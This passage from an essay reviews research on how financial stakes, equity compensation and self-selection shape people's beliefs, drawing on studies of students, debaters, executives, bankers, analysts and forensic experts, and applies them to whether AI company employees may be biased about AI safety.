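This fits Kunda's account. People who know their side while reading can notice and remember what helps it, but people who have already read the file have less freedom to reinterpret it. Kunda describes a similar pattern in other research, where telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced their bias only if they heard this before seeing the evidence.

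But Mayraz points out that the students may not have been thinking wishfully. They knew they would have to bargain, so they may have concentrated on their own side's arguments and remembered those best. A lawyer preparing to argue a case for free might do the same. Mayraz's own experiment involved no preparation, so it is better evidence that the money itself matters.

Uri Gneezy and colleagues found that order also matters when people give advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and could earn a commission for recommending a particular one. Their advice was more biased if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterwards. Greed alone shouldn't explain this difference, because both groups knew about the commission when they made their recommendation. Those who had already judged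 the investments presumably found it harder to tell themselves that the one with the commission was better.

Even stating a preference before making a prediction can affect the prediction. In *Not by desire alone*, baseball fans predicted the results of games involving their favourite team. Prompting them to be consistent increased their bias if they had stated their preference first, but made them more accurate if they had predicted first.

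An engineer who joins an AI company straight from university usually acquires a financial stake before reading most of the evidence about whether the company's models are safe. Someone who studied the question for ten years before joining is like the student who read the file first. If the order of stake and evidence matters in AI as it does in these experiments, the same equity should affect the new graduate's beliefs more.

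But experienced people are affected too. *Self-Persuasion*, by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022), studied international debating competitions, which assign debaters to a side at random. The debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards the side they had to defend, even though debaters should know better than most people that they could just as easily have been arguing the opposite. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and multiplying the reward for accuracy by ten didn't remove it. Like the students in the lawsuit, the debaters had a side to argue, so this is evidence about advocacy more than about pay, though founders are heavily exposed to both.

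### Giving people assets

Owning shares differs from arguing one side of a debate because the owner can watch the shares rise and fall. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), Samuel Hartzmark, Samuel Hirshman and Alex Imas compared how people learn about goods they own and goods they don't. Owners became more optimistic than non-owners after the same good news, and more pessimistic after the same bad news. Non-owners reacted about as much as the news justified, while owners overreacted, apparently because they paid more attention to what they owned.

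This result doesn't fit well with the idea that equity makes people hopeful. If it also holds at AI companies, equity should make employees too optimistic while each new model outperforms the last, and too pessimistic after a serious accident. A survey taken during a boom would find only the optimism, which would look like wishful thinking.

Two studies have examined this question outside the laboratory. In *Valuing Peace*, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo (2019) randomly gave some likely voters in Israel financial assets, either Israeli or Palestinian, before the 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Compared with voters who received no assets, those who did shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process. They couldn't have done this to make money, because one person's vote doesn't move the market.

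The voters became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, whereas wishful thinkers would have told themselves the risks were small. Their financial stake seems to have made them learn about a danger to their assets. An AI company's shareholders might likewise worry more about an accident that would ruin the company, but their shares give them no particular reason to worry about harm that would fall mostly on other people.

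The other study involved a much larger asset, legal title to land. The government had taken over land on the outskirts of Buenos Aires to give titles to the squatters living there. Some of the original owners accepted compensation while others fought in court, so some families received titles and their neighbours did not, for reasons unrelated to the families. In *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that those with titles scored 20 percent higher on an index of beliefs favourable to free markets. For instance, they were more likely to think that a person can succeed without the support of a large group.

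A home is a serious stake, and these families had owned theirs for years, so the study shows that owning something valuable can change people's general outlook and that the change can last. But the families may have learned something true, since someone who can't be evicted really can get further on her own. The study also doesn't show whether owners come to overestimate the chance of an event that would make them richer.

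### Weak and missing effects

Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed experiments on wishful thinking in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found only limited evidence that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. They also discussed how a desire could make people more pessimistic. An engineer with all her savings in one company might imagine the worst to avoid disappointment, which would make her $w$ negative.

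According to *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, most of the results that found an effect came from a single kind of experiment, in which people guess whether the next card from a deck will be a good one. Participants often seem to know the odds, but if they have to say "yes" or "no" and have nothing else to go on, they may as well say what they hope. Similarly, a survey that asks AI builders "Will AI turn out well?" could make them look more biased than one that asks for a probability.

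Mayraz considered whether his students were merely making hopeful guesses. If they were, the bias should have been largest among those who doubted that anyone can predict prices. But the gap was £292 among the doubters and £613 among those who thought prices were predictable. Hopeful guessing therefore probably doesn't explain his result, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

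Kai Barron's *Belief Updating* (2021) reports the clearest null result. Participants stood to earn more if one of two possibilities was true, and they received a series of clues about which one was. Barron found no difference in the weight they gave to good and bad news, whereas wishful thinkers would give more weight to good news. On average, participants revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, and there was no sizeable subgroup of wishful thinkers.

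Barron's result and Mayraz's may both be right. Barron told his participants how reliable each clue was, so they could in principle have calculated the correct answer, which left little room for hope to sway their beliefs. Mayraz's students had only a wiggly line and their own judgment. Predicting whether powerful AI will turn out well is more like the task Mayraz's students faced. Barron's result may be the better guide for questions like next year's benchmark scores, where builders have plenty of data and soon learn whether they were right.

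### From a few pounds to millions

The fact that £12 can bias a student doesn't show that £12 million would have an enormous effect on a founder. Mayraz's theory implies that the shift grows in proportion to the stake, but this can't be true for large amounts. Farmers and bakers with the standard stake differed by £495, so each group had moved by roughly £250. If a student's maximum profit were £1,200 instead of £12, the same rule would move her prediction by £25,000. The whole scale covers only £12,000, so she would be certain of getting the best possible price.

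People with very large stakes aren't certain that the best outcome will happen. Amodei presumably owns a valuable stake in Anthropic, but he still thinks there is a substantial risk of catastrophe. The effect must level off somewhere, perhaps because the second million brings less comfort than the first, or because people run out of arguments they can take seriously. Mayraz ran two sessions with half the usual stake, and the gap was about half as large, but the data were too noisy to show that the stake made any difference. So we can't tell from his experiment where the effect levels off, and a founder might be only slightly more biased than a student.

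Large stakes also give people a reason to find out more. A student has no way to research an invented wheat price, while an investor with millions at risk can hire analysts. Mayraz notes that better information should reduce the bias as well as the uncertainty, but that some uncertainty must remain in fields where well-informed experts still disagree, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Well-informed experts clearly still disagree about AI safety.

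The other difficulty is that most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while an employee may own shares for years. The bias could wear off as she gets used to being rich, or it could grow as she makes friends at work and defends the company in public. A study of American football fans suggests that it needn't wear off. During the 2008 season, researchers collected weekly predictions from the fans, paid them for accuracy and let them see the results. The fans were as overoptimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. They had chosen those teams themselves, so this isn't evidence about an assigned stake, but they received far more feedback than anyone forecasting the long-term safety of AI will get.

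Finally, a lottery measures how a stake affects people who didn't choose it, while almost everyone who owns shares in an AI company chose to own them. An engineer who already thinks the company will do well may not have room to become much more optimistic, so the shares might affect her less than they would a randomly chosen colleague. They might also affect her more, if people prone to wishful thinking are more likely to prefer shares to cash.

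## Can pay also decide who joins?

Pay can raise the average optimism of a company's staff without changing anyone's mind, because it affects who applies for a job and who stays in it. For example, an offer with a lot of equity appeals most to people who expect the company to succeed. This effect counts as sorting in the equation that divides the optimism gap, since those people would have been just as hopeful without the shares. But the effect would shrink or disappear if the company paid everyone in cash, so pay still causes it.

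### How equity filters applicants

Suppose an AI company offers engineers shares that will be worth $500,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors put the chance of success at 20 percent, so they would pay $100,000 for those shares, and that is what the grant costs the company. Two equally good engineers are considering the job, and each could earn $300,000 elsewhere over the same period. One thinks the company has a 40 percent chance of success and the other thinks it has a 10 percent chance. Ignoring risk and the wait for the money, this is how they would value two possible offers:

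| Offer | Cost to the company | Value to the hopeful engineer | Value to the sceptical engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 in cash | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000 in cash plus the shares | $250,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |

Either engineer might take the cash offer, but only the hopeful one would take the shares. She thinks she is getting $50,000 more than anyone else would pay her, while the company saves $50,000.

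In general, an engineer accepts if $s + pG \geq w$, where $s$ is the salary, $p$ is her own estimate of the chance of success, $G$ is what the shares will be worth if the company succeeds, and $w$ is what she could earn elsewhere. Her estimate therefore has to reach

$$p \geq \frac{w-s}{G} = \frac{300{,}000-150{,}000}{500{,}000} = 30\%$$

If engineers' estimates follow a bell curve centred on 20 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, those above 30 percent will average about 35. Before any of their shares had vested, the company's new staff would be about 15 points more optimistic about it than the typical engineer.

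The bar depends on the salary as much as on the shares. If the company cuts the salary to $100,000, the bar rises to 40 percent, and if it pays $250,000, the bar falls to 10 percent. A company that pays more cash than any other employer doesn't filter anyone out in this way, however many shares it adds.

Equity can also affect who stays. Suppose the sceptical engineer had joined anyway, and a rival now offers both engineers an extra $100,000 to leave before their shares vest. The sceptic leaves because he thinks his shares are worth $50,000, while his colleague stays because she thinks hers are worth $200,000. A cash bonus for staying would have been worth the same to both.

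This filter selects for optimism about the company's fortunes, which is closer to optimism about progress than to optimism about safety. An engineer who expects AI to be extremely powerful and rather dangerous may still value the shares highly. But someone who expects a catastrophe before the shares vest has a reason to prefer cash now, so equity may also filter out some of the most frightened applicants.

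### Options for ordinary employees

Employees dislike risk, and someone who already depends on a company for her salary should value its shares at less than an investor would. Paying her in equity saves the company money only if her optimism about the shares more than makes up for this. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) calculated how much optimism that would take. They used a survey from 2000 of American companies that gave most of their staff stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. They worked out whether a middle manager at each company would prefer its actual package of salary and options to a cash salary that cost the company the same.

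A manager with an ordinary dislike of risk who expected the shares to rise by 10 percent a year would have preferred the cash to the options at three of the four companies examined in detail. A manager who was less worried about risk and expected 25 percent a year would have preferred the options at 205 of the 216 companies. That is a high expectation, since it compounds to 144 percent over four years, but these companies' shares had risen by much more than 25 percent in 1999.

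Oyer and Schaefer rejected the more familiar explanation, that options make ordinary employees work harder. At the largest of the four companies, a middle manager held options on about a millionth of the firm. The grant would have been justified as an incentive only if it led each manager to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost him about two cents. If managers could produce that much more with so little effort, the company could surely have found a simpler way to get them to do it.

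These calculations show how optimistic employees would have to be, but nobody asked the employees what they believed. Options may simply be a good way to keep staff, an explanation that also fits the data and requires no optimism. Employees who leave lose their unvested options, which tend to be worth most when the whole industry is booming and rivals are trying to hire staff.

A publicly traded company may be unable to profit from employees' optimism, because an optimist can take her salary in cash and buy shares herself instead of accepting lower pay to get them. Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, included this possibility in their model and concluded that paying optimists in options makes sense if employees prefer the options to ordinary shares, or if the shares are overpriced. They also found that a company gave ordinary employees more options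 after the company's share price had done well, when employees are likely to be most enthusiastic.

The objection is weaker for a private company, because most people can't buy its shares. For many engineers, taking a job there may be the only practical way to invest in it, so its equity should select more strongly for people who are optimistic about the company.

### What a founder's contract reveals

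Founders often have more choice than employees about their financial terms, and their choices can reveal what they already believe. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) showed this with bank loans.

In a simplified version of their model, a founder needs to borrow €100,000. Half of all new businesses go badly, but a business that is going badly can switch to a safe plan and still be worth €120,000. The bank offers two loans:

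- With the short-term loan, the founder repays €80,000 after the first year if the business is going well. If it is going badly, the bank takes it over.
- With the long-term loan, the founder repays €100,000 at the end in either case.

The bank gets back €100,000 on average from both loans. A realistic founder can work this out, and prefers the long-term loan because it leaves her with €20,000 if the business goes badly. An optimist who is sure his business will do well expects to repay €80,000 on the short-term loan and €100,000 on the long-term one, so he takes the short-term loan. The founders sort themselves by choosing different loans, so the bank doesn't need to know what either believes.

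Landier and Thesmar tested this on French entrepreneurs who had started or taken over a business in 1994 or 1998. The entrepreneurs had said whether they expected the business to develop, and tax records showed whether its sales then grew by more than 3 percent. Short-term credit made up a larger share of bank borrowing for those who expected growth that didn't come than for those who forecast correctly, but the difference was only about 3 percentage points.

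A wrong forecast may reflect bad luck rather than optimism, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Landier and Thesmar therefore used the errors that the same people made three years later to isolate the part that persisted, and the estimate rose to 28 points. They call it a "leap of faith" to assume, as this method does, that the later errors are connected with the original loan only through lasting optimism. If taking a short-term loan had itself made founders more optimistic, and the effect had lasted, the later errors would reflect that too.

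They also found that better-educated founders overestimated their companies' growth more often, and founders with industry experience less often. One explanation is that educated people could earn more elsewhere (a higher $w$ in the formula for the two engineers), so they needed a higher estimate of the business for starting it to seem worthwhile. Top AI researchers have excellent alternatives, so those who still found a company may be especially optimistic about it, unless they mainly want the work itself.

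### When companies adjust pay to beliefs

A company that can tell which people are optimists may also pay them differently. *CEO optimism and incentive compensation* (Otto, 2014) identified optimists among American chief executives by their earnings forecasts and how they handled their own stock options. The optimists received smaller option grants, fewer bonuses and less total pay than their peers. This makes sense if options are meant to motivate people, since someone who values each option highly needs fewer of them.

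Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues (2014), in *Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation*, seem to find the opposite. They classified chief executives as overconfident if the executives kept options they could have exercised at a large profit, and found that overconfident chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options and stock. So did overconfident executives below them, whether or not the chief executive was overconfident too.

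Both findings could be correct, because Otto mostly measured amounts and Humphery-Jenner and colleagues measured proportions. Suppose one chief executive earns $10 million, including $4 million in options, and a more optimistic one earns $6 million, including $3 million in options. The optimist has a smaller grant and lower pay, but options make up 50 percent of his pay, compared with 40 percent for the other executive. The studies also define their terms differently, since Humphery-Jenner and colleagues were interested in extreme confidence and Otto in optimism generally.

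Both companies' decisions and people's own choices can affect who owns the most equity, so checking whether those people are the most hopeful is not a good way to judge equity's effect. If companies give optimists smaller grants, as Otto found, people with more equity could be less hopeful on average even if owning shares makes everyone more hopeful. In a University of Texas at Dallas (2016) press release, Vikram Nanda, who worked on the Humphery-Jenner study, suggested that an executive who expects his firm to do very well might also choose to take much of his pay in options and stock.

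The measures of optimism have a related problem. Someone may keep profitable options because he is overconfident, because he knows something good about the company, or because selling would alarm investors. Even if he is overconfident, the options may have made him that way.

A change in pay unrelated to an executive's confidence would be more informative. Humphery-Jenner and colleagues studied one that followed an American accounting rule, SFAS 123(R), which made companies report the fair value of options as an expense. Companies then cut back on options, especially for overconfident chief executives. If those executives had afterwards become less optimistic than similar ones who kept their options, it would suggest that the options had supported their optimism. But the researchers studied company value, found that the cuts reduced it at companies with overconfident chief executives, and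 concluded that the options had been useful incentives.

### Separating the two roles of pay

Economists who study productivity have been more successful at separating the effect of who joins from the effect of pay on people once they have joined. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it switched its installers from hourly wages to payment for each windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. When Lazear compared the same workers before and after the switch, the increase was 22 percent. The rest came mainly from changes in the workforce, since fast workers now had more reason to join Safelite and stay.

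A researcher could do the same with beliefs at a company that switched from cash to equity, by comparing the rise in average optimism among all staff with the rise among those who were there throughout. But companies choose when to change their pay, and may do so just as their prospects improve. Safelite introduced the new system in different places at different times, which reduces this problem, but Lazear couldn't assign it at random.

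Clare Leaver, Owen Ozier, Pieter Serneels and Andrew Zeitlin did use lotteries in a 2021 study of newly hired primary school teachers in Rwanda. They compared two contracts. One paid every teacher a bonus of 20,000 Rwandan francs, and the other paid 100,000 francs to the best-performing fifth and nothing to the rest, so both cost the same on average. The experiment had four steps:

1. A lottery divided the local markets for teaching jobs. In some, the advertisements promised the fixed bonus, and in others they promised the performance bonus. A few markets had both.
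2. People decided whether to apply, knowing only what the advertisement had told them, and the local authorities hired from among the applicants.
3. Once the new teachers were in their posts, a second lottery, which they hadn't expected, decided which contract each school would actually use. Some teachers who had applied for the fixed bonus now worked for the performance bonus, and the reverse.
4. The researchers followed the teachers for two school years and tested their pupils.

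The surprise could have angered teachers who had hoped to win 100,000 francs and now couldn't. The researchers therefore promised an extra 80,000 francs to every new teacher who stayed in the post, so even those on the fixed bonus would get 100,000 in total.

Because the two lotteries were separate, the researchers could distinguish the effect of the contract from that of the advertisement. By the second year, working under the performance contract had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations. The advertisement's effect brought the total to 0.20. The estimated effect of sorting is the difference, 0.04, which is too small to tell from zero.

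But the advertisement did seem to attract a different kind of person. In a game where they could share money with pupils, teachers who had answered the performance advertisement gave away less, yet their pupils learned at least as much. So pay can change the motives of the people who join without visibly affecting their work. Similarly, an AI company that looked only at its engineers' productivity might not notice that its pay had attracted people with unusual beliefs.

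The Rwandan study measured performance and did not ask whether the contracts changed what teachers believed. An AI company could in principle adapt it by advertising cash to some applicants and equity to others, then deciding by lottery what each recruit received. In this invented example, recruits later rate the chance that AI will turn out well from 0 to 100:

| | Receives cash | Receives equity |
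|---|---|---|
| Applied for cash | 50 | 54 |
| Applied for equity | 58 | 66 |

An ordinary survey would show only the 50 and the 66, because people normally receive the kind of pay they applied for. The experiment would show that half of this 16-point gap comes from sorting (58 − 50) and half from the effect of equity on the people it attracts (66 − 58). It would also show that equity has half as much effect on people who applied for cash (54 − 50), so a researcher who gave equity only to that group would underestimate its effect on the people who usually own it.

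Such an experiment would be harder to run than the Rwandan one. Compensating an engineer for losing a valuable grant could be very expensive, and the compensation would have to be in cash so that she no longer had a stake in the company. AI researchers also know each other, so later applicants would probably hear about the second lottery and stop trusting the advertisements.

### Pay for work that others refuse

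Even without equity, the amount of pay can also affect who joins when many people object to the work. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys and wage data with a laboratory experiment. They found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more, and that in the experiment the immorality itself raised wages. The participants who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to end up doing the immoral work, and they also had a relative preference for such work outside the laboratory.

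To see how this could apply to AI, suppose three equally skilled engineers are considering a job at a company whose work many people think is dangerous. The first thinks the work is safe and needs no extra pay. The second thinks it is dangerous but doesn't much care, and would do it for an extra $20,000. The third thinks it is dangerous and cares a lot, so she would need an extra $150,000. If the company has to pay $20,000 above the usual salary to fill its posts, the first two will join.

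Only the first engineer is optimistic. The second has fewer objections because of his values, but in a survey he would report as much worry as the engineer who refused. Schneider, Brun and Weber's results are about people like him, who mind acting immorally less than others do, so they don't show that high pay attracts people who think AI is safe.

If the company raised the extra pay to $150,000, the third engineer would join too, and the average optimism of its staff would fall. Very high pay could therefore make AI companies' staff more representative of engineers in general, at least until the job or the money changes what they believe.

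## What has been found in other professions?

Researchers have studied whether several professions attract people with a certain outlook or produce that outlook in them. People tested at or before entry usually differed from everyone else already. It is less clear whether the work then changes people. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments on expert witnesses, because the experimenters could choose which side each witness worked for. But most of the studies across professions measured behaviour or values, and none isolated the effect of pay on belief.

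### Does economics attract selfish people or make them?

Economics has been studied the most. Its standard models assume that people pursue their own interests, and critics suspect that students who spend years with these models become more self-interested themselves. Nobody pays the students to agree, so any influence must come from lectures and classmates. But that influence is hard to distinguish from self-selection, for the same reasons that the effect of pay is.

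Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player chose in private whether to cooperate or defect. They got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing, so defecting paid more whatever the other player did. Economics majors defected in 60.4 percent of their choices and other students in 38.8 percent. Men defected more often than women, which may explain some of the gap if more of the economics students were men. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the gap was about 17 percentage points.

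The economics students weren't selfish in every situation. When players could promise each other to cooperate, economics students defected about as often as the others (28.6 and 25.9 percent), although nobody could enforce the promises. Frank and colleagues also surveyed professors and found that 9.3 percent of economists gave nothing to charity, compared with 1 to 4 percent in other fields, but the economists reported slightly more volunteer work than average.

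A student may defect because he doesn't mind exploiting his partner, which is a matter of values, or because he believes his partner will exploit him. To check whether this belief could explain the whole difference between economics students and others, Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58 percent said they would still defect, compared with 34 percent of students from other subjects. So the groups differed in more than what they expected of other people.

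None of this shows whether economics lectures made the difference. For that, Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages, using only the games without promises:

| Share of choices to defect | First and second years | Third and fourth years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

Older students in other subjects were much more cooperative than younger ones, while economics students hardly differed by year. About two thirds of the final gap was already there in the first two years, so if teaching caused the rest, self-selection would account for about two thirds. That estimate could be too high, because first- and second-year majors may already have taken several economics courses, and teaching may have caused some of the early gap. It could also be too low, because the older students are different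 people from the younger ones, and the more cooperative majors may have switched to another subject.

Frank and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test by questioning the same students in September and December. They asked two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class whether a business owner who received ten computers but was billed for nine would point out the mistake, and whether a stranger who found a lost envelope containing $100 would return it. They also asked the students what they would do themselves in each situation. The shift towards cynical answers was largest in the economics class taught by a game theorist who stressed the prisoner's dilemma, smaller in the one taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and smallest in the astronomy class.

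Two of the four questions are about what other people will do, so they measure belief. But with only three classes, any other difference between them could have produced the result. Frank and colleagues call their evidence for influence "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists behave differently.

### Donations in Zurich and Washington

Economics students may also treat a laboratory game as a test of what they have learned. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, therefore studied a real choice that students at the University of Zurich make every semester. The university asks each student whether to give 7 francs to a fund that lends money to needy students and 5 francs to one that supports foreign students. The data cover 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students.

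| Share giving to at least one fund | New students | Main stage, after about two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | 68.0% | 56.1% |
| Other subjects | 72.8% | 69.9% |

The new students decided before their first lecture, and they already differed by about 5 points. By the main stage the gap was about 14 points. Two years of economics may have widened it, but many students fail an exam between the two stages, and those who pass may have been less generous from the start.

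The students also divide at this point into economics and business, and most of the drop is among the business students. In the main stage, 54 percent of business students gave, compared with 66 percent of economics students. Even in the first two years, when everyone took the same courses, 61 percent of those who later chose business gave, compared with 73 percent of those who later chose economics. If economic theory made people selfish, it should have affected the economics students most, because they study it most intensively.

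Frey and Meier then compared each student only with himself at other times. This removes any fixed difference between people but leaves only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. They found no detectable effect of an additional semester of economics and concluded that economics education doesn't make people more selfish.

The estimate is less reassuring than the paper's conclusion. By the paper's figures, eight more semesters of economics instead of another subject would lower a student's chance of giving from 50 percent to about 45 percent, with a margin of error from about 34 to 57 percent. The data therefore rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. However, a second version of the same test pointed slightly towards economics students becoming more generous.

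The choice of comparison group also matters. Veterinary students gave less often than economics and business students, at 58 percent, and their lectures probably don't explain the difference. If Frey and Meier had compared economics students only with veterinary students, the economics students would have looked generous.

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington. Economics majors were less likely to donate, and studying economics didn't change that. Among students who took economics courses but majored in something else, the courses reduced donations. Perhaps the majors already thought much as the courses would have taught them to, and had little room to change. If so, researchers who study only people who chose a field will underestimate its effect on others.

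The donations in Washington were $3 each, to a left-leaning activist group called WashPIRG and to a student lobby for affordable tuition. According to Bauman's figures, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, about 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition lobby, the figures were 10 percent and almost 15 percent. Another blog, Offsetting Behaviour, drew attention to the kind of organisation the students were refusing. Even a generous student has a reason to keep his $3 if he thinks an activist group's policies would do harm.

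Bauman answered this kind of criticism in the comments on The Big Questions' *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011), pointing out that economists also give less in Zurich, where the money goes to students in need. This evidence supports him less than it seems to, because nearly all of the gap in Frey and Meier's data came from business students. But the criticism makes the Washington study more interesting as a comparison with AI builders. If students refused to give because economics had changed their view of the policies, the study measured a change of belief.

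### The newest student panels disagree

More recent studies follow the same students over time and compare them with students who took other courses. Their results still differ. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 students from three successive intakes of a business and economics degree. These students became less prosocial (less concerned for others) than a comparable control group, and the youngest changed most.

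Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2025) compared business students with law students over a standard microeconomics course. They found that the two groups differed mainly because of self-selection, and found no evidence that the course had any influence.

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues measured both the values and the beliefs of students in four intermediate microeconomics courses. The courses were taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Girardi's *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* Regardless of their content, the courses had no discernible effect on how selfish the students were or how selfish they thought other people were. The students' policy opinions hardly changed either, except that they may have become less opposed to very restrictive immigration rules.

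A single course may do little to change students' views while a whole degree among like-minded classmates does more, which would reconcile these results. German evidence on political attitudes fits this explanation. Fischer, Kauder and colleagues (2016) compared students in eight fields and found that their attitudes already differed on arrival. After that, only studying economics had a clear influence. Graduating economics students were about 6.2 percentage points more likely to hold pro-market views than economics freshmen. But the researchers compared groups of students at different stages, so some of the difference could have come from sceptics dropping out.

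### Bankers

Finance has a reputation for dishonesty, and it too could either attract untrustworthy people or make people untrustworthy. In 2013 Andrej Gill, Matthias Heinz, Heiner Schumacher and Matthias Sutter asked 265 economics students at Goethe University in Frankfurt about their career plans and tested their trustworthiness in a computer-based experiment. *Financial industry often employs untrustworthy employees* describes this first wave and comes from ECONtribute, a research group to which two of the four belong. The researchers then waited to see where the students found work.

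Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020) report in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* that students who wanted a career in finance were substantially less trustworthy than other students. The same was true of those who took finance jobs several years later, and employers did not screen out the less trustworthy candidates. The published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2022), covers more than six years of early careers.

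The researchers tested the students' trustworthiness before they started work, so a banker's salary can't explain the Frankfurt result. Some students might already have picked up the industry's habits in internships, but that would hardly count as an effect of pay. The researchers didn't test them again on the job, so the study can't rule out that working at a bank makes people less trustworthy.

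Trustworthiness is also more a matter of character than of belief. Whether bankers believed in what they sold is a separate question, which became urgent after the 2008 financial crisis. In the years before the crisis, banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and many of these securities lost their value when house prices fell. According to the "bad incentives" account, bank staff knew the loans were dangerous and kept quiet because of their bonuses.

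In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined how mid-level managers in securitized finance bought and sold their own homes from 2004 to 2006, to test whether they privately expected a crash. A manager who expects prices to fall by 30 percent can save $300,000 by selling a $1 million house and renting for a few years, and he can do so quietly and at no loss to his employer. The average manager neither timed the market nor showed caution, and some groups of managers aggressively increased their exposure to housing. In a preliminary version from 2012, Cheng and colleagues also reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did.

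This is good evidence of sincerity, because people seldom risk their own savings on something they believe to be false. It isn't perfect, since families also buy houses because they have a new baby or a large bonus to spend. Still, a group that saw a crash coming should have been a little more careful than average.

We can't tell from the purchases where the belief came from, because a manager who held it would have bought the same house whatever its source. People who think house prices always rise may have gone into mortgage securities for that reason. Managers may instead have talked themselves into optimism because their bonuses depended on it, or picked it up from colleagues and from their firm's computer models.

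The comparison with the lawyers helps slightly to separate self-selection from the effect of pay. The lawyers also chose to work with property, so general enthusiasm for property doesn't easily explain why they did better than the managers. Lawyers presumably earn fees even in a falling market, which would fit a pay effect, but they differ from the managers in too many other ways for this to be more than a hint. To learn more, a researcher would need to know how the managers treated housing before they joined the business, or after they left it involuntarily.

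### Analysts who say nothing

Stock analysts publish more favourable forecasts and recommendations about companies than unfavourable ones. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found a reason for this other than pay. According to a Stanford University press release, analysts start covering a company when their information about it is good and stop when it turns bad. An analyst who loses faith in a company often stops writing about it instead of publishing an unfavourable report, so her last report remains favourable.

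Suppose an analyst studies 20 companies, overvaluing ten by 5 percent and undervaluing the other ten by 5 percent. Her errors average to zero. But if she likes the ten she overvalues and publishes only on those, every valuation she publishes is 5 percent too high. Sorting of subjects, rather than people, can therefore make someone with balanced opinions look like an optimist.

The analysts' preferences had some basis, so their favourable coverage contained real information. McNichols and O'Brien found that return on equity, a measure of profit relative to the owners' investment, was higher at companies that analysts had just added than at those they already covered. It was lower at companies they dropped and lowest at companies that no analyst covered. Even so, readers who saw only the published reports would get too rosy a picture of companies in general.

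Many stock analysts work for investment banks, which earn fees by selling companies' new shares, and a hostile report could lose the bank a client. Several studies in the 1990s, including one by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, linked these business ties to more favourable recommendations. But a company that needs a bank has good reason to choose one whose analyst already admires it, so the favourable opinion may have come first and brought in the fees.

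Even if the fees influence the reports, they may not influence what the analyst thinks. She might recommend a share publicly and advise her brother against it. Analysts also have reason to avoid being too optimistic, because it can damage their reputations and lose them their jobs. Checking analysts' private investments, as Cheng and colleagues checked the bankers' houses, would help to separate what they believe from what they publish, but it wouldn't show whether the belief or the business came first.

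### Experts hired by one side

*Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists three possible explanations for why a psychologist paid by the prosecution testifies that an offender is dangerous. She may be a hired gun who says what the client wants. She may sincerely lean towards her own side without noticing. Or she may be an outlier whose unusual views the lawyers knew about when they picked her. Only the second explanation is motivated belief, and the third is sorting.

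Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), designed an experiment that removes the outliers. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. (Other accounts give from 99 to 118 participants, perhaps because they count at different stages.) The files were real, but the evaluations had no effect on the offenders' trials. Each expert scored the offenders using two standard methods of assessing risk.

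Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert on the prosecution's side would give a higher score than a randomly chosen expert on the defence's side about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. The other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues attribute the effect to only "some" experts.

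The lawyers hadn't chosen these experts for their views, so the difference must come from working for a side. But the experiment varied the side, not the fee, so it measures loyalty to a client and doesn't show whether a larger fee would increase that loyalty. In this respect it resembles the experiments on students and debaters who had to argue one side of a case.

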